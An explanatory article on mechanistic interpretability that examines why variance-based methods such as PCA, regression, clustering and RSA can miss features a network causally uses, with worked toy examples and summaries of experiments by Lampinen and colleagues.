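# Whether interpretability methods find every feature that causes a model's behaviour

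## What it means for a set of causal features to be complete

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers design the training procedure, but training determines the computations inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that studies those computations directly. Its researchers look for the properties of an input that a network computes on the way to an answer, and for the steps that turn those properties into output. They often produce a list of the features or components that cause a behaviour, and such a list can be incomplete even if every entry is correct.

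A missing feature hardly matters if the goal is to change a behaviour, since that takes only one feature that works. But showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability requires knowing that no feature is missing. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that showing such an absence calls for internal analysis, because behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present.

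### Activations, features and circuits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them layer by layer. At each layer it computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers treat the activations for one token at one layer as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still often study, has 12 layers and a main vector of 768 numbers per token. Each layer adds to that vector through attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately.

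A feature is a property of the input that the network computes: that a sentence is a complaint, say, or that the subject of the verb is plural. Often a direction in the activations carries it. A direction is a fixed pattern of weights across the entries of the vector. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products gives a single number, which measures how strongly the feature is present. If every feature worked this way, the vector *h* for an input *x* would be roughly a sum of directions *φ*, each scaled by its strength *α* on that input:

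*h*(*x*) ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + *α*₃*φ*₃ + …

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model represents each feature as a single direction in its activation space. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found features that no single direction captures.

Most neurons, the single units of a network, do not each stand for one feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews evidence that individual neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot simply treat each component as a candidate feature. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features in a vector than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. If that is right, a vector of 768 numbers may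 hold many more than 768 features, and researchers could infer little from its size about how many there are to find.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a behaviour. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes one in models of three to four billion parameters. The models see up to a dozen sentences with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", and then label a new sentence correctly. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the vector of the label that follows it. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with those stored classes and copy out the matching label. About two dozen other heads make the model less likely to output whichever label came last.

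### Proposing candidates and testing them

To explain a model's behaviour, researchers usually first use a discovery method to propose candidate features. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Regression estimates how the activations relate to a property the researcher has already chosen. Clustering groups activations, or units, that behave alike. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few directions in a large dictionary.

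These methods analyse activations as they occur, so what they find is correlation. A simple classifier may read a property off the activations with high accuracy even though nothing later in the network uses that property. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe this as the difference between "decodable" and "used". Researchers therefore change the activation and observe the output. According to Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, the discovery step yields candidates, and a candidate becomes a finding only when intervening on it shifts behaviour in the predicted direction.

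Three interventions do most of the work.

- **Ablation** removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to its average over many inputs or to zero.
- **Patching** replaces an activation with the value it took in a run on another input. In an example from Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, the researcher records an activation while the model reads "The managers", inserts it while the model reads "The manager", and measures how far the model's preference moves from "is" to "are".
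- **Steering** adds a direction to the activations in order to push the output one way. Gao and Gao add it at the strength the model itself uses and compare the result with that of a random direction of the same length.

A feature is causal if altering its internal representation changes the model's output. Let *M* be a measure of the behaviour, such as the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. For a given input, a component's effect is *M* in the normal run minus *M* in the run where the component is altered.

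### Causal, sufficient, complete

A successful intervention on a feature supports only the claim that the feature is causal on the inputs tested. A stronger claim is that a set of features suffices for the behaviour, meaning that the network behaves much as before when the researcher ablates everything outside the set. Faithfulness is how closely the network's behaviour after this ablation matches its original behaviour. Completeness is a different claim, that the set includes every causal feature.

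Munigety's experiment shows how the modest claim differs from the others. GPT-2 small was given sentences of the form "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and found features that respond to particular names. Ablating one of these features lowered the relevant score by about 0.7 logits (the raw units in which a model scores possible next tokens), so the features are causal. The intact model's average lead for the right name was 3.73 logits. When Munigety ablated fifteen of the features together, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts. Accuracy is a coarse measure, because the lead can shrink a good deal before the wrong name wins, but something besides those fifteen features must have kept the right name ahead.

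Sufficiency does not guarantee completeness either. If two features can each produce the same answer alone, a list with only one of them passes the test for sufficiency but omits the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study from which Munigety took the task, reports a case close to this. The circuit it identified, run without the rest of the model, came within 13% of the full model's score. But when the researchers disabled the main heads that copy the name to the output, other heads copied it instead. The researchers concluded that a close match in score was not enough for a complete account, and made completeness a separate criterion. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "circuit non-uniqueness" for the general situation, in which two different circuits reproduce a behaviour to within the same tolerance. Each may lack parts that the other contains.

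Papers often blur these distinctions in their wording. Joshi and colleagues compared 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, using language models as raters under human oversight. In 53.5% of cases, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. A common example was writing "the circuit" after an experiment that had shown only that some circuit has an effect. When they excluded conventional phrases of this sort, the share fell to 47%. They stress that the count measures how claims are worded, and does not show that the findings are wrong.

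### Precision and recall

Precision, the share of listed features that are truly causal, measures how correct the list is. Recall, the share of all truly causal features that are on the list, measures how complete it is.

Suppose ten features in a network cause some behaviour. A discovery method proposes eight candidates, and interventions show that only six of them affect the output. Reporting only those six raises precision from 75% to 100%, but recall stays at 60% because the four missing features were never among the candidates.

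We can calculate recall in the example because it stipulates the number ten, but nobody knows that number for a real network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, states that completeness cannot be tractably computed unless the true set of causally relevant components is already known, so it includes a model for which that set is known. Another option is to treat circuits that people have worked out by hand as the correct answer. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) does this, but notes that these circuits probably contain superfluous connections and lack some important ones. A method would therefore lose points for finding a real connection that the hand-made circuit lacks.

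### A definition with four blanks to fill

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a complete circuit as one that includes all the components the model uses for a behaviour. To make this testable, we call a set of features complete if it includes every feature of the chosen kind that contributes causally to a stated behaviour, on stated inputs, by more than a stated tolerance.

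The score *M* defines the behaviour being explained, so the choice of score excludes some causes. In the task with Anna and Tom, the usual score is the gap between the two names. A feature that leads the model to expect a person's name, and so raises both names equally, doesn't change that gap. A list that omits this feature can be complete for the choice between the names but still miss a cause of the next-word prediction.

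Completeness depends on the inputs, because a network may use different features on different prompts. A list that is complete for one sentence pattern may be incomplete for another pattern or another language.

Completeness also depends on the kind of unit being listed, such as neurons, attention heads, directions, or entries in an autoencoder's dictionary. A complete list of heads may reveal little about features, since one head can handle several. If the units are coarse enough, completeness is trivial. "All twelve layers" is a complete list of what GPT-2 small uses, but it explains nothing about the model's behaviour. Mueller describes a related trade-off, in which a search that finds more of the causes also produces a longer and less readable description.

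A tolerance has to limit the combined effect of everything left out, as well as the effect of each omitted part. Gao and Gao found heads in the middle layers that each account for no more than 5% of the effect under study, while the top twenty together account for between 64% and 92%. A researcher who tested these heads one at a time and ignored any that accounted for 5% or less would discard all of them and miss most of the mechanism.

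Papers use "completeness" in different ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it for a score of how much of the behaviour survives when the circuit is ablated, where zero is ideal. Barez and colleagues use it for how much of a behaviour the identified components account for. Such scores are evidence about completeness in the sense defined above, but they can be good even when a causal feature is missing.

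### Why full access does not give a full list

It seems odd that interpretability methods could miss a feature that causes a neural network's behaviour, because researchers can record every activation, set any of them to any value and rerun the same input as often as needed. Sharkey and colleagues say that biological systems do not permit this level of access and control. Mueller even calls neural networks complete causal graphs, meaning that the network's own computation fully explains how any valid input becomes an output.

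Full access to a network gives researchers a complete record of its numbers. Features are patterns in those numbers, but the record doesn't show which patterns the network uses. A space of 768 dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. Finding one that affects the model's behaviour does not rule out others. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, when a chat model declines a harmful request. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but there may be unidentified structures elsewhere in the network that also affect refusal.

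Units that can be counted pose a different problem because they can have too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, and Munigety used patching to recover the known circuit for the naming task in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. But if a head matters only when another is disabled, only a test that alters both will detect its effect. The 144 heads form 2¹⁴⁴ possible groups, or about 2 × 10⁴³, and heads are among the coarser units that researchers study.

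### Two questions about the procedure

Researchers must choose which features to test, and their results depend heavily on how they choose. In *Representation biases* (2025), a Google DeepMind article written mainly for neuroscientists, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues ask whether the statistical step systematically misses features that a network uses. They also ask whether the causal check can show that nothing is missing, since its targets generally come from PCA, regression or clustering. They started from experiments, published in 2024, on networks trained to compute features that the experimenters had chosen. Because the true list of features was known, they could see which ones the standard analyses revealed.

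## How PCA, regression and clustering select features

According to Lampinen and colleagues, many common analyses use variance as a stand-in for importance. They treat a signal as a major feature if it accounts for much of the variation in the activations, while a signal that accounts for little looks minor or goes unnoticed. Whether a method works this way depends on what it optimises.

### A layer with two features

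Consider a layer with only three activations. On each input it computes

*h* = (3*a*, 0.5*b*, *n*)

Here *a* and *b* are features of the input, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *n* is noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. All three are independent. The network outputs the signs of the first two coordinates and ignores the third. The only causal features are *a* and *b*, and they matter equally, since reversing *a* always reverses one output and reversing *b* always reverses the other.

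The variances of *a*, *b* and the noise are 9, 0.25 and 1, which add up to 10.25. So *a* explains 87.8% of the variance, *b* 2.4% and the noise 9.8%. But *a* and *b* differ only in scale, and a later layer can undo that difference with a larger weight.

In a real network each neuron would carry a mixture of features. Rotating the three coordinates into such a mixture would not change the results below, because the methods depend on distances and angles between activations.

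### PCA

PCA takes a set of activations, subtracts their average, and finds the direction *v* of length 1 along which they vary most:

maximise Var(*v* · *h*), subject to ‖*v*‖ = 1

PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are called principal components, and PCA also gives the variance along each. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, explains that they are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix. For any given number of dimensions, the leading components give the best approximation to the data in squared error, so researchers often keep the first few and discard the rest.

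In the example, the first component is the coordinate with *a*, the second is the noise and the third is the coordinate with *b*. Keeping the first two components preserves 97.6% of the variance but loses *b* entirely. A plot of these two would show two groups clearly separated by *a*, with a shapeless spread within each. It would not show that half of the network's answers depend on something other than *a*.

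Variance in real language models can be more lopsided than this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the first principal component accounts for more than 90% of the variance at each of layers 3 to 7, leaving less than 10% for all other directions combined. In versions of the model with random weights, the first component at those layers never reaches 5%, so training produced the imbalance.

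PCA can still find causal features. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used it to find a direction that separates two languages. Adding that direction to the activations reliably changed the language several families of models wrote in. Removing the direction did not completely erase the language's identity, so the paper describes the direction as one part of a broader representation.

PCA has had mixed results on benchmarks. Barez and colleagues report that it did worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts and at steering, although it has beaten sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating a feature. They also see a limitation in the requirement that principal components be at right angles to one another, since a network's features often correlate or partly overlap.

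### Regression in two directions

Regression needs each input to be labelled with its value for the chosen property. It fits a linear relation between those values and the activations, and can predict the values from the activations or the activations from the values.

Predicting the activations from the features is common in neuroscience. If *z* is the list of feature values for an input, here (*a*, *b*), the method chooses a matrix of weights *W* to

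minimise the average of ‖*h* − *Wz*‖²

Regression returns the weights and the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the remaining squared error divided by the total variance. In the example it recovers the weights exactly, 3 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*. But *b* adds little to the variance explained, which is 87.8% with *a* alone and 90.2% with both. A researcher who ranked candidate features by variance explained would put *b* near the bottom. One who had never thought of *b* would see 12.2% of the variance unexplained and might attribute it all to noise, although a fifth of it comes from *b*.

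Probing runs the other way and predicts a feature from the activations. A linear probe for *b* chooses weights *w* to

minimise the average of (*b* − *w* · *h*)²

and returns those weights together with a measure of accuracy. In the example the solution is *w* = (0, 2, 0). Doubling 0.5*b* gives *b*, so the probe is right on every input. The small scale of the feature is no obstacle, because the weight can grow to compensate.

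Variance matters again when there is noise in the same direction as the feature. If each coordinate carried independent noise with variance 1, a probe could explain 90% of the variation in *a* but only 20% of the variation in *b*. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights to prevent overfitting, is similarly biased towards high-variance features. Without the noise, a penalty of strength 1 still shrinks the predictions to 90% of their correct size for *a* and 20% for *b*, but it doesn't change their signs.

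The larger limitation is that someone has to think to look for *b*. Barez and colleagues note that methods of this kind often do better than sparse autoencoders when researchers have labels, but cannot discover a feature that nobody has named. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), for example, researchers fine-tuned a language model in two stages on different data, and a linear probe could then tell from the activations which stage the material in a prompt came from. They found this signal because they had a specific question about it. PCA gave no hint of it. The first ten components together explained less than 30% of the variance, and the groups overlapped completely in a plot of the first two.

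A probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses the property. A probe for whether *n* is positive would be right every time, even though the network ignores the third coordinate.

### Clusters and distances

*K*-means clustering takes the activations and a number of clusters *k*. It places *k* centres so as to

minimise the average of ‖*h* − nearest centre‖²

and returns the centres and the group to which each activation belongs. With two clusters, the best split in the example is by *a*. It removes all the variance of the first coordinate, and the average squared distance falls from 10.25 to 1.25.

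Four clusters allow one more split within each group. Splitting the activations by *b* would remove the 0.25 of variance that *b* contributes. Splitting the noise at zero removes more, about 0.64, because the positive and negative halves of a bell curve with variance 1 have averages of about 0.8 and −0.8. So *k*-means returns four clusters that differ in *a* and in the sign of the noise, with the two values of *b* mixed evenly in each. By eight clusters, *k*-means does better if it separates some activations by *b*. But this layer has only one direction of noise, while a real layer may have hundreds of directions with more variance than *b*.

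Researchers also cluster neurons by which inputs activate them. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a neuron carrying two features can be grouped with neurons that carry only the stronger one, or left out of an analysis because its responses look mixed.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems, such as two networks or a network and a brain, without matching their neurons. For each system the researcher computes a distance between the activations for every pair of inputs *i* and *j*, for example

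*D*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*h*(*i*) − *h*(*j*)‖²

and then correlates the two tables of distances. RSA does not fit anything. Its result is the correlation, which researchers take as the similarity of the two representations. They can also correlate a network's distances with a table that records only whether the two inputs differ in some property.

In the example, a difference in *a* adds 36 to the squared distance between two inputs, a difference in *b* adds 1, and noise adds 2 on average. The distances therefore correlate at 0.99 with a table for *a* and at 0.03 with a table for *b*. The imbalance is greater than in PCA, because the first coordinate has 36 times the variance of the second but contributes 36², or 1,296, times as much to the variance of the distances. A second network that computed only *a*, with the same scale and its own noise, would correlate at 0.98 with the first. RSA would rate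 the two as almost the same, although the second cannot answer the question about *b*. Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern in networks they trained.

### Variance and sensitivity

None of these objectives includes the network's output. Suppose someone replaced the later layers with ones that output the sign of the noise and ignored *a* and *b*. PCA, both kinds of regression, *k*-means and RSA would return the same results, because the activations and labels would not change.

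How much a direction contributes to the output depends on two things: how much the activations vary along it, and how strongly the output responds to a change in it. If an output *y* is linear, and moving one unit along a direction *v* changes it by *s*, then the variance that this direction contributes to the output is

Var(*v* · *h*) × *s*²

Wu and Pillow give this relation for signals that pass from one brain region to another. To apply it to the example, suppose the network divides the first coordinate by 3 and doubles the second to get two scores, then takes the sign of each score.

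| Coordinate | Variance | Sensitivity of its score | Variance × sensitivity² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3*a* | 9 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.5*b* | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| *n* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

PCA ranks the coordinates by the first column of numbers. The last column shows their correct contributions, which are equal for *a* and *b* and zero for the noise.

For outputs that are not linear, a similar relation holds as an upper limit. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, review results from engineering, where modellers need to know which uncertain inputs they can safely ignore. If the inputs are independent and one of them is normally distributed with variance *σ*², the share of the output's variance that involves this input is at most

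*σ*² × (average squared gradient) ÷ (total variance of the output)

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with the input. An input with little variance can have a large effect on the output, but only if the gradient with respect to that input is large somewhere. PCA would be a reasonable guide if the output were about equally sensitive to every direction, because ranking directions by variance would then rank them by effect.

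An image classifier in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) comes close to that case. The paper replaces the 512 activations in the second-to-last layer of ResNet18, a standard image network, with an approximation from their top principal components. Nine components, which held 90% of the variance, kept accuracy within 0.05 percentage points of the original 86.84%. With eight, accuracy fell by about 3 points. Such a layer feeds directly into the choice between classes, so training is likely to spread the activations out along the directions that the output depends on.

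A similar experiment on the middle of a language model gave a different result. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) tested blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2 small, measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. The intact model scored 47. With 256 of the 768 dimensions, which hold about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity rose to 145. With eight dimensions and about 95% of the variance, it was 3,441. The model evidently needed directions that PCA would discard for having too little variance.

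Salfati's explanation is less convincing than the result. Salfati argues that importance is variance times sensitivity, and that sensitivity, measured with small random nudges and averaged over tokens, is about the same in all 768 dimensions. But if sensitivity is uniform, importance should be as concentrated as variance, and removing the low-variance directions should do little harm. More likely, the average response to small nudges does not predict the effect of removing hundreds of directions at once. Some of the damage may also come from feeding later blocks activations unlike any in training.

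### Computation on encrypted data

In the example, *b* is faint but easy to read. Lampinen and colleagues also consider a limiting case, homomorphic encryption, in which a system computes with information that no simple method can read. Homomorphic encryption is a family of techniques for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it first. Each step takes encrypted values and produces a new one, which decrypts to the result that the same step would have produced on the original data.

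A much simplified version uses signs. Suppose that a network has to compute the product *ab*, which shows whether *a* and *b* agree. Instead of *a* and *b* it stores *r*₁*a* and *r*₂*b*, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are secret signs, each +1 or −1 at random and drawn afresh for every input. Each stored value is then equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the feature is, so a probe on the stored values does no better than chance. But multiplying them gives

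(*r*₁*a*) × (*r*₂*b*) = (*r*₁*r*₂) × (*ab*)

This is the right answer, encrypted with the key *r*₁*r*₂. The network has computed with *a* and *b* without holding either in readable form. Real encryption schemes can do this for any calculation made up of additions and multiplications, not just for multiplying signs.

The case shows that a system can, in principle, use a feature systematically even though nothing in its activations resembles that feature. PCA, clustering and linear probes could all miss the feature, so their failure to find it would not show that it is absent. A researcher with full access to the network would also have the key, since the network needs it to produce a readable answer, but they would still have to know which values to combine and how.

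Trained networks are unlikely to work like homomorphic encryption, mainly because it requires so much computation. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that such constraints push learning systems towards simpler formats. A network has a fixed number of layers and neurons, and any that it used for encrypted arithmetic would not be available for the task. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs, but not hiding the steps that lead to them.

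Separately trained networks often develop similar representations, which is also some indirect evidence for simple formats. Lampinen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Efficiency and the learning process may lead different systems to the same formats, or the similarity may come mostly from the easiest features, which dominate every system's activations and therefore every comparison. If the second explanation is right, the similarity is little evidence about the harder features.

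### Bringing the output into the search

If variance is a poor guide, one remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. In the example, this turns the three coordinates into *a*, *b* and *n*, each with variance 1, so PCA can no longer rank them. However, whitening amplifies the noise along with the faint feature. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, the few that matter would be lost among the rest. Lampinen and colleagues raise this objection to ignoring variance. In their simplest network, which gives two answers, all but two of the dimensions in the last hidden layer must be irrelevant to behaviour.

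Whitening does help *k*-means in the example. Splitting by *a* or by *b* now removes a variance of 1, while splitting along the noise direction removes 0.64, so four clusters recover both features. This works because *a* and *b* each take just two values and form tight groups, while the noise follows a bell curve. *k*-means would separate the values of any other two-valued input property just as readily, even if the network ignored that property.

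Other remedies use information from further along in the network. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes the activations *h* of one layer and the activations *y* of a later one. It looks for a direction in each so as to

maximise corr(*u* · *h*, *w* · *y*)

Correlation does not depend on scale, so the amount of variance along a direction does not affect CCA's result. If *y* consists of the two scores in the example, CCA finds *a* and *b* with a correlation of 1 each, and the noise has a correlation of 0. Reduced-rank regression, the main subject of Wu and Pillow's tutorial, instead chooses directions in *h* that explain as much of the variance in *y* as possible. This method takes the later layer into account but still favours whatever varies most there.

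Wu and Pillow stress that reduced-rank regression detects correlation, not causation, and the same is true of CCA. This is a serious weakness when these methods are applied to language models, because noise that no layer uses can travel from layer to layer in the main vector, and it will correlate almost perfectly with its later copy.

Salfati applied CCA to Mistral 7B, a language model with 4,096 dimensions, to find the directions in a middle block that best predict the final block. The top 128 CCA directions predicted the final block better than the top 128 principal components did, and the two sets overlapped by 4%. This small overlap is not strong evidence that the directions with the most variance differ from those the model uses, because two random sets of 128 directions would overlap by about 3%. Some of the CCA directions may also reflect chance, since the calibration set had only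 8,192 tokens, or two per dimension.

Gradients come closer to measuring use, because they are calculated from the network's own later layers. The Local Interaction Basis, which Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, developed at Apollo Research, combines them with PCA:

1. Whiten the activations, dropping directions with almost no variance.
2. Compute the gradients of everything in the next layer with respect to these rescaled directions, over many inputs.
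3. Find the directions with the largest gradients overall, drop those with none, and scale the rest by their influence.

In the example, whitening gives *a*, *b* and *n*. The first score has a gradient of 1 with respect to *a*, the second has a gradient of 1 with respect to *b*, and both have a gradient of 0 with respect to *n*. The procedure, which amounts to multiplying variance by sensitivity, therefore keeps both features and discards the noise.

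Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with PCA on a small image classifier and on a network that does modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock). Their method isolated more of the features that the computation depends on than PCA did. On two language models, one of them GPT-2 small, it brought no substantial improvement, and they concluded that its current form does not suit large language models. One possible reason is that the method allows no more features than dimensions, which rules out superposition.

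A related idea, filtered PCA, weights each activation by a function of the output before computing the covariance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows that this weighting removes directions irrelevant to the output in simple models with normally distributed inputs. It warns against treating the calculation as a general theorem.

Gradients can also miss features, because they describe only what happens near the current activation. The final answers in the example are signs, and a sign does not change when its coordinate moves from 0.5 to 0.49. The gradient of both answers is therefore zero on every input, and a search based on these gradients would miss both features. The search succeeds only if it uses the scores that come before the signs. Kucherenko and Iooss caution that in highly nonlinear models, a ranking by gradients can differ greatly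 from a ranking by share of the output's variance.

The most detailed measurements in language models come from *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026). The paper reports how strongly the next-word probabilities of four models, with seven to nine billion parameters, respond to a small change in each direction. For a given context, most of the sensitivity lay in a small part of the space. The median effective number of directions was between 23 and 47 depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions.

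They then used this to improve probes. An ordinary linear probe for a concept often found a direction with little effect on the output. When they restricted each probe to the 128 directions with the greatest average sensitivity, median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved by 17% in one model and 118% in another. These probes still need labels for every concept, so they would find a better direction for *b* only if a researcher already suspected that *b* was there.

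A search without labels would have to work from the sensitive directions themselves. These account for only about 1% of the dimensions, but they change from one context to the next. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that best promotes a given concept in different contexts, and found that the results were almost at right angles in early layers. In most of the models, their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for right angles) stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. A list of sensitive directions from one set of prompts may therefore omit those that matter on another. Averaging over many prompts favours directions that matter often, so a feature that the network rarely uses can again rank near the bottom.

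## Experiments on features that a network uses but represents weakly

We chose the scales of *a* and *b* in the example above, so it doesn't show whether training produces such an imbalance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to output several properties of each input separately. They chose the properties, so they knew which features the networks had to compute. Every feature had the same role of determining one output.

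### An easy feature and a hard feature

The simplest network in these experiments is a multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers, of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and two outputs. Its input is a list of zeros and ones (32 of them according to the paper's main text, 64 according to its appendix). If *A*, *W*, *X*, *Y* and *Z* are five of these inputs, the correct outputs are

easy = *A*

hard = (*W* + *X* + *Y* + *Z*) mod 2

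The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of its four inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. All other inputs are random, and the network has to learn to ignore them. In the main runs, the experimenters copied *A* into four input positions so each feature had four relevant inputs. With a single copy, the gap between the features was slightly smaller but the pattern was the same.

The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later, but by the end of training it got both right on every input in a separate test set. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) then used regression to measure how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. Each output is a weighted sum of this layer's activations, so the network extracts both features from it in the same way. Yet they reported that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about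 5%.

The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, particularly while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. The easy feature's role did not change during that time, since it still determined one output.

### What PCA, t-SNE and RSA show

A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed in each. Lampinen and colleagues then ran the network with only the leading components of this layer. With two components, it still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than guessing on the hard feature. Accuracy on the hard feature did not improve until they kept at least four components. When they removed the leading components and kept the rest, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

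The hard feature moves further down the ranking of components as the network computes more easy features. In a network that computed one easy feature and one hard one, the hard feature separated along the third component. With two, three and four easy features, it separated along the fourth, fifth and sixth. Lampinen and colleagues expect that in a network with hundreds of features, some complex but important ones would disappear from any typical plot. That is a long extrapolation from four easy features, although the hard feature consistently moved down one component for each easy feature added.

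t-SNE, which arranges points in a plane so that near neighbours stay close together, did somewhat better. When there was one easy feature, its plots showed the hard feature clearly. With four easy features the plots broke up into many clusters, and without labels it was difficult to see that a further feature separated them.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares networks' activations, gave misleading results about which networks computed the same features. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of features. Two networks that both computed the same pair of hard features were less similar to each other under RSA than either was to a network that computed only easy features. Other measures of distance and correlation gave similar results.

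A linear probe would find the hard feature at once if it were trained on the right label, but that label would be difficult to guess. There are 35,960 ways to choose four inputs out of 32, and a network could compute many functions of each choice besides the sum modulo 2.

### Steering with both features

A regression can detect activity that the network does not use, so Lampinen and colleagues checked the two representations by steering. For each feature, they subtracted the activations that the regression predicts when the feature is absent from those it predicts when the feature is present. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference vector and recorded the network's answers.

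Steering along the easy feature's vector reversed the easy answer on every test input and left every hard answer unchanged. Steering along the hard feature's vector reversed every hard answer and disturbed the easy answers only when the steering was extremely strong. The network therefore uses both features to produce its answers, despite the tenfold difference in variance.

A smaller change in the network's activations was also enough to reverse the hard answers. If a feature is present half the time, the variance it explains is a quarter of the squared length of its difference vector. The easy feature explains 50% of the variance and the hard feature 5%, so the easy feature's vector is about √10, or 3.2, times as long. The output weights compensate by amplifying the hard direction more, just as a later layer could compensate for the small scale of *b*.

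The researchers could construct the hard feature's vector only because they had labels for it. Someone who began with the first two principal components could have confirmed the easy feature by steering and stopped there. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this omission would be easy to notice in their network, because the strongly represented components would leave one of the two outputs unexplained. An omission is harder to notice in language models because they do not have a separate output for every feature.

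Variance can still affect what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of the finished networks, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly reliable, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

### Why the easy feature explains more variance

One cause is the order in which the network learns the features. To test this, the experimenters trained the network on one feature before introducing the other. Starting with the easy feature made little difference, since the network learns it first anyway. Starting with the hard feature narrowed the gap, but once training on the easy feature began, it soon overtook the hard one.

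Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, to determine whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, a network can check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately for the first without the second and for the second without the first. The two methods produce different intermediate results, and no linear transformation turns one set into the other. A network that mixes such methods computes the hard feature along many directions, and the final answer accounts for only part of the activity along them. An easy feature such as *A* has no comparable alternative methods.

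Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with a separate label for each of the 16 combinations of the hard feature's inputs. These labels capture all activity that depends only on those four inputs, however the network computes the feature. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first. In some of these cases, the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more variance than the easy feature did.

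Learning order and multiple methods therefore explain most of the imbalance in this network. But the correction does little to help find unknown features, because it requires knowing which inputs the feature depends on. It also counts all activity related to those inputs, although the output depends only on whether their sum is odd. The direction that represents this answer remained comparatively weak.

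How often a feature occurs also affects how strongly the network represents it. In another experiment, the network computed two easy features and two hard ones. One easy feature and one hard feature were each present in half of the examples, and the other two were each present in only 10%. The rare features explained less variance than common features of the same difficulty, although the network computed all four perfectly. The researchers attribute this to common features in effect receiving more training updates, so that the network learns them earlier.

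Part of this effect is simple arithmetic. A feature that is present with probability *p*, and whose difference vector has length *d*, contributes a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*) × *d*²

For *p* = 0.5 the first factor is 0.25, and for *p* = 0.1 it is 0.09. With a difference vector of the same length, the rarer feature would therefore explain only 36% as much variance as the more common one. A feature present in one example in a thousand would explain only 0.4% as much. A method that ranks features by variance would place such a feature near the bottom even if the network represented it very distinctly whenever it occurred.

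Lampinen and colleagues found that how strongly a transformer represents a feature also depends on factors that have little to do with the feature's importance. When a transformer reported, one after another, several features of a string of letters, those it reported earlier generally explained more variance just before the output. In other transformers that answered questions about English sentences, a noun's identity, which has many possible values, explained much more variance than whether the noun was singular or plural.

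### Exceptions to the pattern

Complex features sometimes explain more of the variance in a network's representations than simple ones do. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to name the colour, texture and shape of an object. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance. In ResNets, which add each block's output to its input, shape explained the most, even though these networks learned colour first and shape last. When the images contained two extra objects and the labels had only two values, colour and texture again explained more variance than shape.

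How strongly a feature is represented can also differ between parts of one network. In transformers that classified strings of nested brackets, the representations just before the output were biased towards the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket. But in the last layer of the encoder, which reads the input, nesting depth explained the most variance.

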